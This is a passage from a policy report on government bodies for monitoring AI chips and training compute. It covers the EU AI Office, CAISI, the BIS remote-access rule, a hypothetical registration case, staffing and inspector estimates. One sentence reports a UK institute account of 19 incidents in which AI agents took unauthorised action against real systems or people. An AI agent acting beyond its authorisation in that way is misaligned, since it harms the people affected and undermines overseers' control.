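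The EU gave AI-specific powers to a new body, the AI Office, which is a unit of the European Commission and not a separate agency. The United Arab Emirates set up a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data in June 2026, and a Kenyan bill would create an AI commissioner. A new regulator does not also have to promote trade, and the legislature can fit its powers to the job. However, it starts without inspectors, records or experience with chip owners, and as in the EU, its rules may take years to become enforceable. Existing institutions also resist losing authority to new ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that incoming committee leaders in Congress were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

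The last option is a small office that directs existing regulators. Britain has something like it, since it governs AI through many regulators without a general AI statute. The office can cost little, and the regulators already have inspectors and records. It works only if the law lets the coordinator give instructions. Otherwise each regulator can carry on as before. In October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later, two cabinet departments were arguing in public over AI chips. Clayton had little time to prevent that, but the episode suggests that appointing a coordinator does not by itself settle who decides.

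### What twenty jurisdictions have built

The best evidence on how governments assign this work in practice is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). A "middle power" here is a jurisdiction that has influence over AI rules but hosts no developer of the most advanced models. The twenty include Britain, Japan, the EU, Kenya and Peru, but not the United States or China.

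Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched gazettes, statute databases and official guidance in each jurisdiction. They recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The final collection contained 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills.

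These documents name 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Governments created 31 of them for AI. The other 113, close to four in five, already existed, and 29 of those have no formal AI mandate. The largest group is the 53 ministries and departments, followed by 33 sector regulators. Only nine bodies are classed as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those are safety institutes with no enforcement power.

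The older bodies hold most of the legal authority. About 48% of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 AI-specific bodies do: the EU AI Office, two Emirati bodies and the Kenyan commissioner, whose post exists only in the bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU AI Office can act on what it finds. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law.

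These numbers are more useful as a caution for designing compute monitoring than as a measurement of it. The researchers did not look for duties to report chips or training runs, and they left out defence and national-security instruments, so the count may miss some of the agencies that control chip exports. They also recorded each body's formal powers but not its staff or budget. A government that assumes its AI institute can take on compute monitoring should still check what the institute can legally demand.

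Older regulators have an advantage over new ones because they already know the companies they oversee and have power over them. The study gives the example of finance, where banks follow a supervisor's guidance even though it is not law. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence. Energy regulators and customs services have similar relationships with companies that build data centres, and could probably get information from them sooner than a new AI regulator could.

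The drawback of using existing regulators is that their duties are tied to the events they were created to monitor. Customs officers see a chip when it crosses the border but have no reason to check it again when its owner resells it within the country. An energy regulator can see how much electricity a site uses but not which chips it runs. A legislature that relies on these agencies still has to require owners to report their chips, resales and changes of use.

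Schwab and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction has a body whose job is to combine reports from several companies. Each company reports on its own product or service. This is a serious gap for compute, because only combined reports can reveal a training run split among several cloud providers. The lead agency needs an explicit duty to combine them.

The wording of a threshold also affects who can apply it. A clerk can check whether a developer's declared figure exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. South Korea combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with two other conditions, a test of whether the model is state of the art and a test of severity, so officials need engineers to help them apply the rule.

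### Where the expertise is

The American technical centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. Congress has never formally authorised it, so a president or commerce secretary can reorganise it at will.

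The US centre for AI safety has $10 million a year, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. It hired a director in April and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre as a tiny division that has stopped publishing its research.

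In October, the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA. A White House official said one reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check while the centre publishes nothing.

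A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* lists the centre's tasks as writing voluntary standards, evaluating AI systems and monitoring progress. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government, but FedScoop does not mention a duty to report compute.

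The House science committee approved a bill to write the centre into law on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hopes the House will pass the summer's AI legislation in the month left before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who led the June draft with Obernolte, may instead go ahead without him on a revised version of another joint bill, the FRONTIER Act.

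The UK AI Security Institute has more resources, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests what models can do, how much they would help someone trying to cause harm, and how well their safeguards hold. In July 2026 it published an account of 19 incidents, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Few public bodies could have produced that evidence. But the institute cannot make a developer change a model, and Schwab and colleagues note that it has no statutory mandate and tests only models that companies choose to submit.

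Neither CAISI nor the British institute has a legal right of access to data about compute. Their engineers could help a lead agency interpret job logs, but a statute would have to make the engineers available to the agency and place them under the same secrecy rules as its own staff.

The EU AI Office handles data on compute. It receives developers' notifications and can demand documents that include the compute used for training. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work covers much more than the largest models. The Commission funds the office from the EU budget. The office has also sought contractors for five areas of risk, including loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has a contract to support the office's methods for assessing that risk.

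A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model meets the threshold or poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", and the Commission can then use its investigative powers. The office can therefore learn of a model that its developer failed to declare. However, the experts need a reason to suspect a model, and chip owners do not regularly send them data.

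### Who held the pen on the BIS rule

BIS issued the remote-access rule in the name of its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this distancing unprecedented and a possible sign that coordination on export controls had broken down, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. WilmerHale read the announcement as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule.

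Most of what is publicly known about the quarrel concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm that reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, and Megaspeed says there is no evidence of illegal shipments. BIS began investigating in 2024 and passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. *The New York Times* reported that the transfer came after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators. A person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia intervened, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

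The Treasury wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names companies that need a special licence to receive US technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured this for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). Curi and Caputo report in *Scoop* (2026) that Bessent had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a White House meeting eight days earlier why the company was not listed. Their sources say Lutnick feared escalating the trade war with China. Commerce denies that the conversation took place.

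On paper, Lutnick's Commerce Department shares the decision with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The four form a committee that can add a company to the list by majority vote under the export regulations, consulting the Treasury when appropriate. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result. According to Curi and Caputo, the committee had not added a company in more than a year. Then, ten days after Bessent's interview, it added Megaspeed and six others.

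It is less clear whether Commerce also resisted the remote-access rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that the administration was already working on the rule in August. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finishing the text and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. It therefore seems unlikely that Commerce wanted nothing to do with the rule. The announcement shows that BIS did not want to be seen as the rule's author, but no official has said why.

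The Treasury could draft a rule, but the rule had no force until BIS issued it, because Congress gave export regulation to Commerce. An agency with that authority can block other agencies by waiting, which leaves them no refusal to challenge. Burris's *Trump Cabinet brawl* reports that Bessent said of the government's powers, "we have all the authorities that we need", and that they only needed to be implemented.

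Giving two departments shared authority over listings would make this worse, since either could then block a decision. It would be better to leave the decision with one agency and set a deadline. If most of the committee asks for a listing, the agency should have 30 days to publish it or explain to the president in writing why it won't. Protecting trade talks may be a legitimate reason, but the president should weigh it openly against the security risk. The statute can also bar trade negotiators from deciding individual enforcement cases.

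A right to be consulted is much weaker than such a deadline. The new rule lets Commerce add countries to its licensing list in consultation with the secretary of state or the national security adviser, as Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) explains, but neither official can make Commerce start the process.

The agency that will administer a rule should also write its first draft. Companies now have to ask BIS what the rule means, although BIS says other people wrote it.

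### The first 30 days of a case

In a hypothetical country, the law requires the owner of any site with more than 5,000 AI chips to register it with a lead agency, which can demand records, inspect sites and issue fines. A grid company notices that a building listed as a cold store draws about 30 megawatts day and night. If the load comes from servers like those in the earlier example, 20,000 chips would account for 25.5 megawatts, and cooling for most of the rest.

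| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Energy regulator | Receives the grid company's report |
| 2 | Energy regulator | Sends the address and load to the lead agency |
| 3 | Lead agency | Finds no entry in its register and asks customs for import records |
| 5 | Lead agency | Asks the owner how many chips are on site and who uses them, with ten days to answer |
| 15 | Owner | Replies that the site has 6,000 chips, which a film studio rents |
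| 16 | Lead agency | Calculates that 6,000 chips need under 8 megawatts and applies for a warrant |
| 19 | Inspectors and institute engineers | Count 20,000 chips and copy the job logs |
| 26 | Technical institute | Reports that one job has used most of the chips for weeks, in a pattern typical of training |
| 27 | Lead agency | Sends the findings to the owner, who has three days to respond |
| 30 | Named official in the lead agency | Fines the owner for failing to register and for a false answer, and orders the customer to report the run |

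The official does not stop the run, because nothing so far shows that the model is dangerous. The owner can appeal to a court.

This investigation is quick, but still slow compared with the pace of a training run. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 20,000 chips perform about 7 × 10²³ operations a day. A run that started on the first day would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 15, just as the owner's misleading answer arrived, and would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ by day 30. It would take about 145 days to reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, so the agency would still have time before that point.

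The case is most likely to stall on day 2. If the law treats a single customer's electricity use as confidential, the energy regulator may be able to share only regional totals, so it cannot give the lead agency the suspicious address it needs to investigate. The legislature can prevent this with a narrow exception under which the energy regulator must send the lead agency the address and load of any site above 10 megawatts that the agency's register does not explain. Ten megawatts is roughly the power used by 8,000 H100s, so the exception would leave households and nearly all businesses alone.

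Customs secrecy causes a smaller delay on day 3. The agency can proceed without import records, but it will have less to show the judge. On day 16 it may discover that the energy regulator was allowed to share its data only for planning, not as evidence, in which case the warrant application fails. If the institute's engineers have no legal right to see company secrets, they can't read the job logs after day 19 until lawyers write an agreement. The data-sharing clause should therefore cover use as evidence and access by technical advisers, as well as the first report.

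A referral to prosecutors can also stop the registration case. If inspectors find that someone smuggled the chips into the country, the lead agency should give that evidence to prosecutors and continue with the registration case, because a criminal investigation can take years. Megaspeed was added to the Entity List about a year after BIS referred its case to the Justice Department.

The outcome depends on which agency leads. An export-control agency could pursue the smuggling, but if the owner bought the chips legally at home, it would have no basis for sending the letter on day 5. A technical institute could send the letter, but the owner could ignore it. A coordinating office could bring the energy regulator, customs and the institute together on day 2, but one of them would still need the power to demand a chip count. A new AI regulator could have every power in the table but might have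 no inspectors to send on day 19 if it were in its first year.

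## Staffing: the roles, the numbers and the cost

The investigation of the supposed cold store depended on engineers, investigators and lawyers who could use one another's work within days. Whoever sets up a monitoring body has to decide which specialists to hire, how to organise them and how many to budget for.

### Ten roles

A small body can give two of these roles to one person, but somebody has to do the work of each.

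| Role | Daily task | Usual background | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and server engineer | Identifies equipment and works out what it can do | Chip design or data-centre operations | Equipment list with the speed of each site |
| Machine-learning engineer | Reads job logs and estimates the size of training runs | Training large models | Compute estimate with a margin of error |
| Data analyst | Compares the chip registry with customs, power and licence records | Statistics or fraud detection | Ranked list of mismatches |
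| Investigator | Interviews people, traces owners and secures evidence | Customs, police or financial crime | Case file that a court will accept |
| Export and administrative lawyer | Checks the legal basis of each demand and drafts orders | Trade law or regulatory litigation | Requests, warrant applications and decisions |
| Overseas officer | Visits foreign sites and deals with the host government | Investigation or diplomacy, with the local language | Report on where the chips are and who uses them |
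| Intelligence liaison | Searches secret reports and gets permission to use them | An intelligence agency | Lead that colleagues can follow openly |
| Economist | Estimates what evasion earns and what compliance costs | Industrial economics | Advice on fines and on the cost of new rules |
| Security officer | Controls and records access to company data | Information security | Access list and log |
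| Case manager | Assigns work, keeps deadlines and reports disagreements | Running large investigations | Timeline and a file ready for decision |

Engineers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explain to investigators what threat a technology poses, which helps the investigators choose cases, obtain warrants and file charges (*Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). They also determine whether an item needed a licence, and testify about it in criminal cases. In mid-2025, BIS had 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 criminal investigators.

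A machine-learning engineer can check a developer's figure by calculating it in two ways. Suppose the customer in the cold-store case says it trained a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token.

- From the declared model: 6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, where the first term is six times 100 billion.
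- From the hardware: about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by day 30, as calculated earlier for the 20,000 chips.

The declared run is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips could have done twice that much computation in that time. The customer may still be telling the truth, because the two figures agree if the chips ran at 12% utilisation instead of 40%. Abandoned runs would also explain part of the gap. To decide between these explanations, the engineer needs the chips' performance records and enough experience of training models to know which explanations are plausible.

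The economist's work affects whether a fine deters anyone. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the owner of the 20,000 chips would earn about $29 million in 30 days, so a fine of $1 million would be a minor expense.

Overseas officers need languages as well as technical knowledge, because an officer who cannot read a lease or a customer contract has to rely on the operator's account of it. According to Tom's Hardware, a US Senate inquiry found that BIS had only 11 export control officers to cover the whole world, and that the Commerce Department had too few China specialists and Chinese speakers.

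An agency often cannot show a secret report to the company it concerns or to a court. The intelligence liaison therefore looks for an unclassified record that supports the same suspicion, such as a shipping document, so that an investigator can question the company without revealing how the government knew to ask.

### Mixed teams or professional departments

In a permanent mixed team, several of these people work together on the same group of companies. The team might have a case manager, two investigators, an engineer and an analyst. Alternatively, each profession can have its own department, and investigators send requests to those departments.

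BIS is closer to the second arrangement. Its engineers work in Export Administration, which also handles licences. Its agents work in Export Enforcement, and its lawyers belong to a third office. If 150 investigators carry 23 cases each, as the 2026 budget document reports, they have 3,450 cases in total, or about 105 for each of the 33 technical staff. Many of those cases will be dormant at any one time, but an investigator with an urgent question still has to wait behind many others.

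A mixed team avoids the queue and gets to know its companies, but it uses scarce people inefficiently. Ten teams need ten machine-learning engineers, even if half of them have no job logs to read that month. An engineer who works only with investigators also has no peer nearby to notice mistakes, and may become attached to the team's theory of a case. Most BIS field offices have only about 10 to 12 agents, according to a former senior agent interviewed by Export Compliance Daily (2025). At the ratio of one technical specialist to five investigators, an office that size would get two specialists, who could hardly cover both chips and machine tools.

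The two arrangements need different rules.

| | Permanent mixed team | Separate departments |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Members learn the basics of one another's work, and specialists spend a few weeks a year with their own profession | Staff train within their profession and practise together on mock cases |
| Shared vocabulary | A short glossary, which daily contact will correct | Request forms with fixed definitions, because the reader cannot easily ask what the writer meant |
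| Clearances | Every member needs clearance for the team's most secret file, unless the liaison removes the secret parts | A few people in each department need clearance, and they must be available when a case arises |
| Sign-off | An engineer from outside the team checks the technical finding | Each department signs its own part, by a deadline that the case manager can enforce |

The vocabulary matters because the professions use the same words for different things. An export lawyer can say that a data centre "transfers" a chip by taking on a Chinese customer, even if the chip never moves. An engineer takes "transfer" to mean moving data over a network. "Performance" can mean a chip's theoretical speed or the speed it reaches in practice. If a clerk enters a rack of 72 chips as one unit, the registry undercounts the chips by 71.

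Mixed teams suit cases with short deadlines, while professional departments are better at hiring, training and review. A monitoring body can combine them by posting engineers and analysts to teams for a year or two while their department remains responsible for their careers and checks their findings. BIS already does something similar with investigators, some of whom work inside FBI offices in 14 cities. The lawyer and the security officer should report to someone outside the team, since part of their job is to refuse things the team wants. If the engineer disagrees with the team's conclusion, the case manager should record the disagreement in the file for the deciding official.

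### What BIS has asked for

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the best-documented example of an agency that polices AI chips, although it also controls exports of many other goods. In April, the administration proposed nearly doubling BIS's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026 (White House 2026, Budget Appendix).

| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, estimate | Fiscal 2027, request |
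|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $190 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Export enforcement | $91 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Export administration | $75 million | $82 million | $118 million |
| Management and policy | $30 million | $31 million | $31 million |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 497 | 629 | 1,051 |

A full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year, so the count is lower than the number of posts when some are vacant. The request covers 1,077 posts. It includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 posts for finding leads and pursuing cases, and 38 engineers (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026). It would also raise the number of officers stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

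Some law firms' summaries differ from the official figures. *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* (Easterling, 2026) describes the 1,077 posts as additions, but 1,077 is the total. An article on Mondaq gives about $255 million for enforcement, but the Budget Appendix and the testimony of BIS's head, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), both give $301 million.

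The 40 new overseas officers appear to be among the 290 agents, so adding them separately would probably count them twice. Kessler told Congress that enforcement would grow from 299 posts to 669, an increase of 370. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) lists 290 agents, 57 posts for leads and cases, and 23 support specialists, which already add up to 370.

The agents and support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each. This is high but not unusual for US law enforcement. The Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance* shows the FBI asking for $311.7 million for 686 posts, or about $454,000 each. A government setting up an inspectorate needs to budget for much more than salaries. In the 2026 column of the Budget Appendix, pay and benefits come to about $211,000 per full-time equivalent, out of total spending of about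 $374,000. The rest covers costs such as travel, rent, equipment and services from other agencies.

The main argument for the expansion is workload. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared its 23 cases per agent with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. (The summary of the same document gives 26 cases and another 19 leads.) It calculated that 193 more agents would bring its caseload into that range. Dividing the same cases among 343 agents gives about ten each, which is only just within the range.

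A ratio copied from the FBI does not show how many people BIS needs, or what kind. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that BIS has not assessed its long-term workforce needs, including the size and composition of its staff. BIS last did such an assessment in 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025). The controls on advanced chips came six years later. The case for more staff is still strong, but nobody has publicly shown that 290 agents and 38 engineers is a better mix than, say, 200 agents and 100 engineers.

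### What Congress has funded

As of 5 December 2026, Congress has not approved the increase. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, 2026), and the committee approved it by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. The Senate version would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

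The government is running on a stopgap that mostly continues 2026 funding until 11 December, and the Senate has passed none of the year's spending bills (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The White House is preparing for another stopgap that would last until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Agencies on stopgap funding tend to hire more slowly and usually cannot start new programmes (Mondaq, *FY2027 Federal Funding*).

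The transition period for BIS's remote-access rule ends on 17 February 2027, so licence applications are likely to arrive while BIS still has roughly its 2026 budget.

The final amount may be lower than the request, as it was the previous year. BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, a 59% increase. The Senate committee proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and BIS received $235 million, which gave it about two-fifths of the increase it wanted. It used that money to expand abroad, from 12 overseas officers in mid-2025 to 25 a year later.

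### Bigger fines and slower licences

BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, and by July 2026 it had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. Recent cases include a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials and a $95 million penalty for the software company Cadence. Kessler argues that many companies used to treat penalties as a cost of doing business, and that officials approved licences for sensitive technology too readily.

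That is a reasonable argument for heavier fines. More agents could also finish cases sooner. BIS's head of enforcement has asked Congress to extend the time limit for export cases from five years to ten, which suggests investigators are running out of time on some of them.

Exporters complain instead about delays and too little communication from BIS. Nearly 20% staff turnover and reviews lasting months cut the number of licences BIS processed by about 25% and left a backlog worth billions of dollars, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. An article on Mondaq cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that BIS is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. MeriTalk reports that some companies have told Congress's auditors that BIS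 has become better at dealing with compliance problems, but that they want quicker answers about what its rules mean and more consultation before it issues them.

The 2027 request would do little about this. Export administration, the part of BIS that issues licences, would get $36 million more. About $20 million of that is for investigations that lead to tariffs, and $11.7 million is for the 38 engineers, whose licence determinations support enforcement cases. Only about $4 million remains for everything else, including rising pay.

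Some of the delay may be deliberate, since the administration thinks its predecessor approved too much. But careful review also takes staff, and poor guidance makes monitoring harder. A company that cannot find out whether a shipment needs a licence may guess wrong, and an investigator who could have been looking for smugglers then has to deal with the mistake. Licence applications and compliance questions are also one of the main ways BIS learns who is buying chips.

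### Do agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", according to Mondaq. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that penalties have averaged more than $3.3 million per agent per year since 2012, which is within that range at nearly seven times the $485,000 cost of a new post.

A few very large cases dominate that average. The telecoms company ZTE alone accounted for $1.19 billion in 2018, and the disk-drive maker Seagate for $300 million in 2023. In the last fiscal year before the 2026 request, BIS imposed about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines. That is about $77,000 for each of 150 agents, or a sixth of what an agent costs.

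Penalties have swung similarly in recent years, from about 18% of enforcement spending in 2024 to more than three and a half times spending in 2025. BIS then imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, nearly all of which appears to come from the Applied Materials settlement.

Congress could not predict what the next agent will bring in even from a reliable average. Managers presumably put their existing agents on the most promising large cases, so new agents may get smaller ones. But agents with 23 cases each are surely neglecting some valuable ones. For the requested agents and support staff to return three times their cost, annual penalties would have to rise by about $456 million, more than BIS imposed in all of 2025. A tenfold return would require an increase of $1.5 billion a year.

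Fines go to the Treasury, so they do not fund BIS directly. The White House lists only about $8 million a year in BIS receipts from outside sources. But when officials justify a budget by the fines it will produce, managers have a reason to look for cases that produce fines. A large manufacturer with money and good records is then a more attractive target than a shell company that has already moved its chips and emptied its bank account, even though the shell company may matter more for monitoring compute.

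Fines are also a somewhat perverse measure of the agency's success, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect nothing. Large manufacturers are worth pursuing because they control the supply of chips, and a $252 million settlement makes every other manufacturer check its customers. That checking is the benefit, so Congress should ask for evidence of it. Better measures would include the share of randomly inspected sites whose chips match their records, the time BIS takes to answer a licence application, and the number of diverted chips it finds. The agency should also never keep the fines it imposes.

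### An illustrative estimate of inspectors

The number of inspectors depends on how much certainty the government wants. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

If 1% of the chips registered at a site are missing, inspectors who look for 300 chips chosen at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The size of the site makes almost no difference as long as it has many more than 300 chips.

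The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends heavily on the share that is missing. For a 95% chance of detecting the loss, they need to check for 59 chips if 5% are missing, but nearly 3,000 if only 0.1% are. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the 758 chips that exceed BIS's remote-access threshold are less than 1% of the total, so inspectors would need to check for about 390 to have the same chance of detecting a loss of that size.

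The inspectors have to pick serial numbers from the registry and ask to see those chips, because a sample taken from the racks can never include a chip that has left the building. A thorough visit would also sample from the racks, to check for chips that nobody registered. The inspectors must see the chips themselves or verify their identity electronically, since an operator could otherwise copy serial numbers from a list.

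Suppose the country has 200 sites, and a team of three visits each twice a year for two weeks. An inspector has 44 weeks a year for visits after leave, holidays and training.

- Visits: 200 sites × 2 = 400 a year.
- Work: 400 visits × 3 people × 2 weeks = 2,400 inspector-weeks.
- Staff: 2,400 ÷ 44 ≈ 55 inspectors.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and rounds up to whole people.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lighter case | Heavier case |
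|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 200 | 100: 28 inspectors | 400: 110 inspectors |
| Visits per site each year | 2 | 1: 28 inspectors | 4: 110 inspectors |
| People per team | 3 | 2: 37 inspectors | 5: 91 inspectors |
| Weeks per visit | 2 | 1: 28 inspectors | 3: 82 inspectors |
| Working weeks per inspector | 44 | 48: 50 inspectors | 30: 80 inspectors |

Because the assumptions are multiplied together, small errors in the same direction compound. If the true values of the first four are each 25% higher than assumed, the country needs about 133 inspectors instead of 55.

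A larger sample requires more inspectors because each visit takes longer. At ten minutes a chip, finding 300 chips takes 50 hours, which three people can do in about two days. They have the rest of the two-week visit to copy logs, interview staff and write the report. Finding 3,000 chips would take the same team more than four weeks, so the whole visit would last nearly six weeks and the country would need about 157 inspectors. A government that wants to detect very small losses should probably first make electronic checks reliable enough to replace most of this work.

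End-use checks by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) take much less work than the six inspector-weeks assumed here. BIS reports more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries in a year when it had about a dozen officers abroad. If those officers had done all of them, each check would have taken less than two working days, including travel and paperwork. Agents from the United States did some of the checks, so the real average was somewhat longer. A short check can confirm that servers reached the right address but leaves no time to read job logs.

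At the $485,000 per post that BIS has requested, 55 inspectors would cost about $27 million a year. This excludes the analysts, lawyers and other staff at headquarters, and the time they lose to false alarms. If every team includes an engineer, about 18 of the 55 must be engineers, roughly half the 38 that BIS has requested for all the technologies it controls.

### Recruiting and keeping specialists

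The former official Matthew Borman told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that BIS has trouble finding and keeping such people, partly because they can earn more in industry. Those who left the enforcement agencies in the first months of 2025 included senior engineers, division directors and leading experts on the export regulations. BIS had the equivalent of only 497 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, although its 2024 budget had allowed for 585 posts, so new funding does not automatically lead to more staff.

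The Budget Appendix implies an average basic salary at BIS of about $138,000 in 2026. The top salary on the ordinary US civil-service scale was $195,200 in 2025, and an experienced machine-learning engineer at a leading AI company can earn several times that, including company shares. Congress could allow a higher scale for these posts, as it already does for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal bank regulators, but the pay would probably still not match what the companies offer. Borman pitched recruits on the agency's mission and the chance to have "a lot more responsibility a lot sooner", but he acknowledged that keeping them was a further challenge.

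Turnover increases the number of people an agency must hire. BIS needs 422 more people to grow from 629 to 1,051 full-time equivalents. If a fifth of its present staff left during the same year, it would also have to replace about 126. At the same rate, 11 people would leave the illustrative inspectorate each year. If each replacement needs six months of training before doing useful inspections, the country has to employ about 60 inspectors to get the work of 55.

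Secondments can bring in people who would not take a permanent government job. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofit organisations for two years, extendable to four. The employer and the agency can share the salary, which helps to close the pay gap. The Act does not cover ordinary commercial companies, where most people with experience of the largest training runs work. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the agency has to recruit those people outright or hire their former colleagues from universities.

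Fellowships, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science's placements of scientists in federal agencies, usually last a year or two. They work well for analysis and designing methods but poorly for investigations, because a fellow may leave before a case reaches court, and the defence will want to question whoever estimated the compute. An agency should therefore have a permanent engineer repeat and sign any estimate it might use as evidence.

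Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the relevant experience is concentrated in a few companies. A former Google engineer may be the best person to inspect a Google data centre but may own Google shares or hope to return. US criminal law already forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests, or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. It also permanently bars former officials from representing anyone else before the government on a specific matter they personally played a substantial part in.

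These laws leave gaps for a monitoring body. An engineer can leave for a compute provider and, without appearing before the agency, advise that company on how inspectors choose their samples. A founding statute could forbid former staff from doing such work for a year or two and require them to keep inspection methods confidential permanently. A much longer ban would discourage the engineers the agency most needs, since few will accept government pay if the job also keeps them from taking their next one. The agency can require new recruits to sell their shares in companies it oversees and keep them off their former employer's cases for two years. It then needs engineers from several companies, or nobody will be free to inspect the largest ones.

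## Drawing on chip makers, cloud companies, insiders and auditors

Even a well-staffed government inspectorate will work mostly from information that private companies and their employees hold. Nvidia knows which firms it sold chips to, data-centre landlords know how much power each tenant has contracted for, and compute providers know which customers used which machines and for how long. Without their help, officials know only that a shipment crossed a border or that a building draws a lot of electricity.

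These sources also have their own interests. A chip maker profits from the sales it is supposed to question, and a cloud provider profits from the rentals. A public body therefore needs a second source for anything important, preferably one that made no money from the deal.

### What compute providers can do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Airlines already do this kind of work when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, and banks have similar duties against money laundering. The paper gives compute providers four functions: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. One provider serves many developers and can identify the largest by their usage, so a regulator would deal with far fewer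 companies than a bank supervisor does.

| Function | What providers already have | What the law now requires |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guards, access controls and network defences | The EU puts security duties on developers of the largest models, not on companies that only rent out chips |
| Keeping records | Billing data, including chip-hours and chip types | Suppliers must report some shipments to five countries under the US remote-access rule, and Malaysia has announced a disclosure duty |
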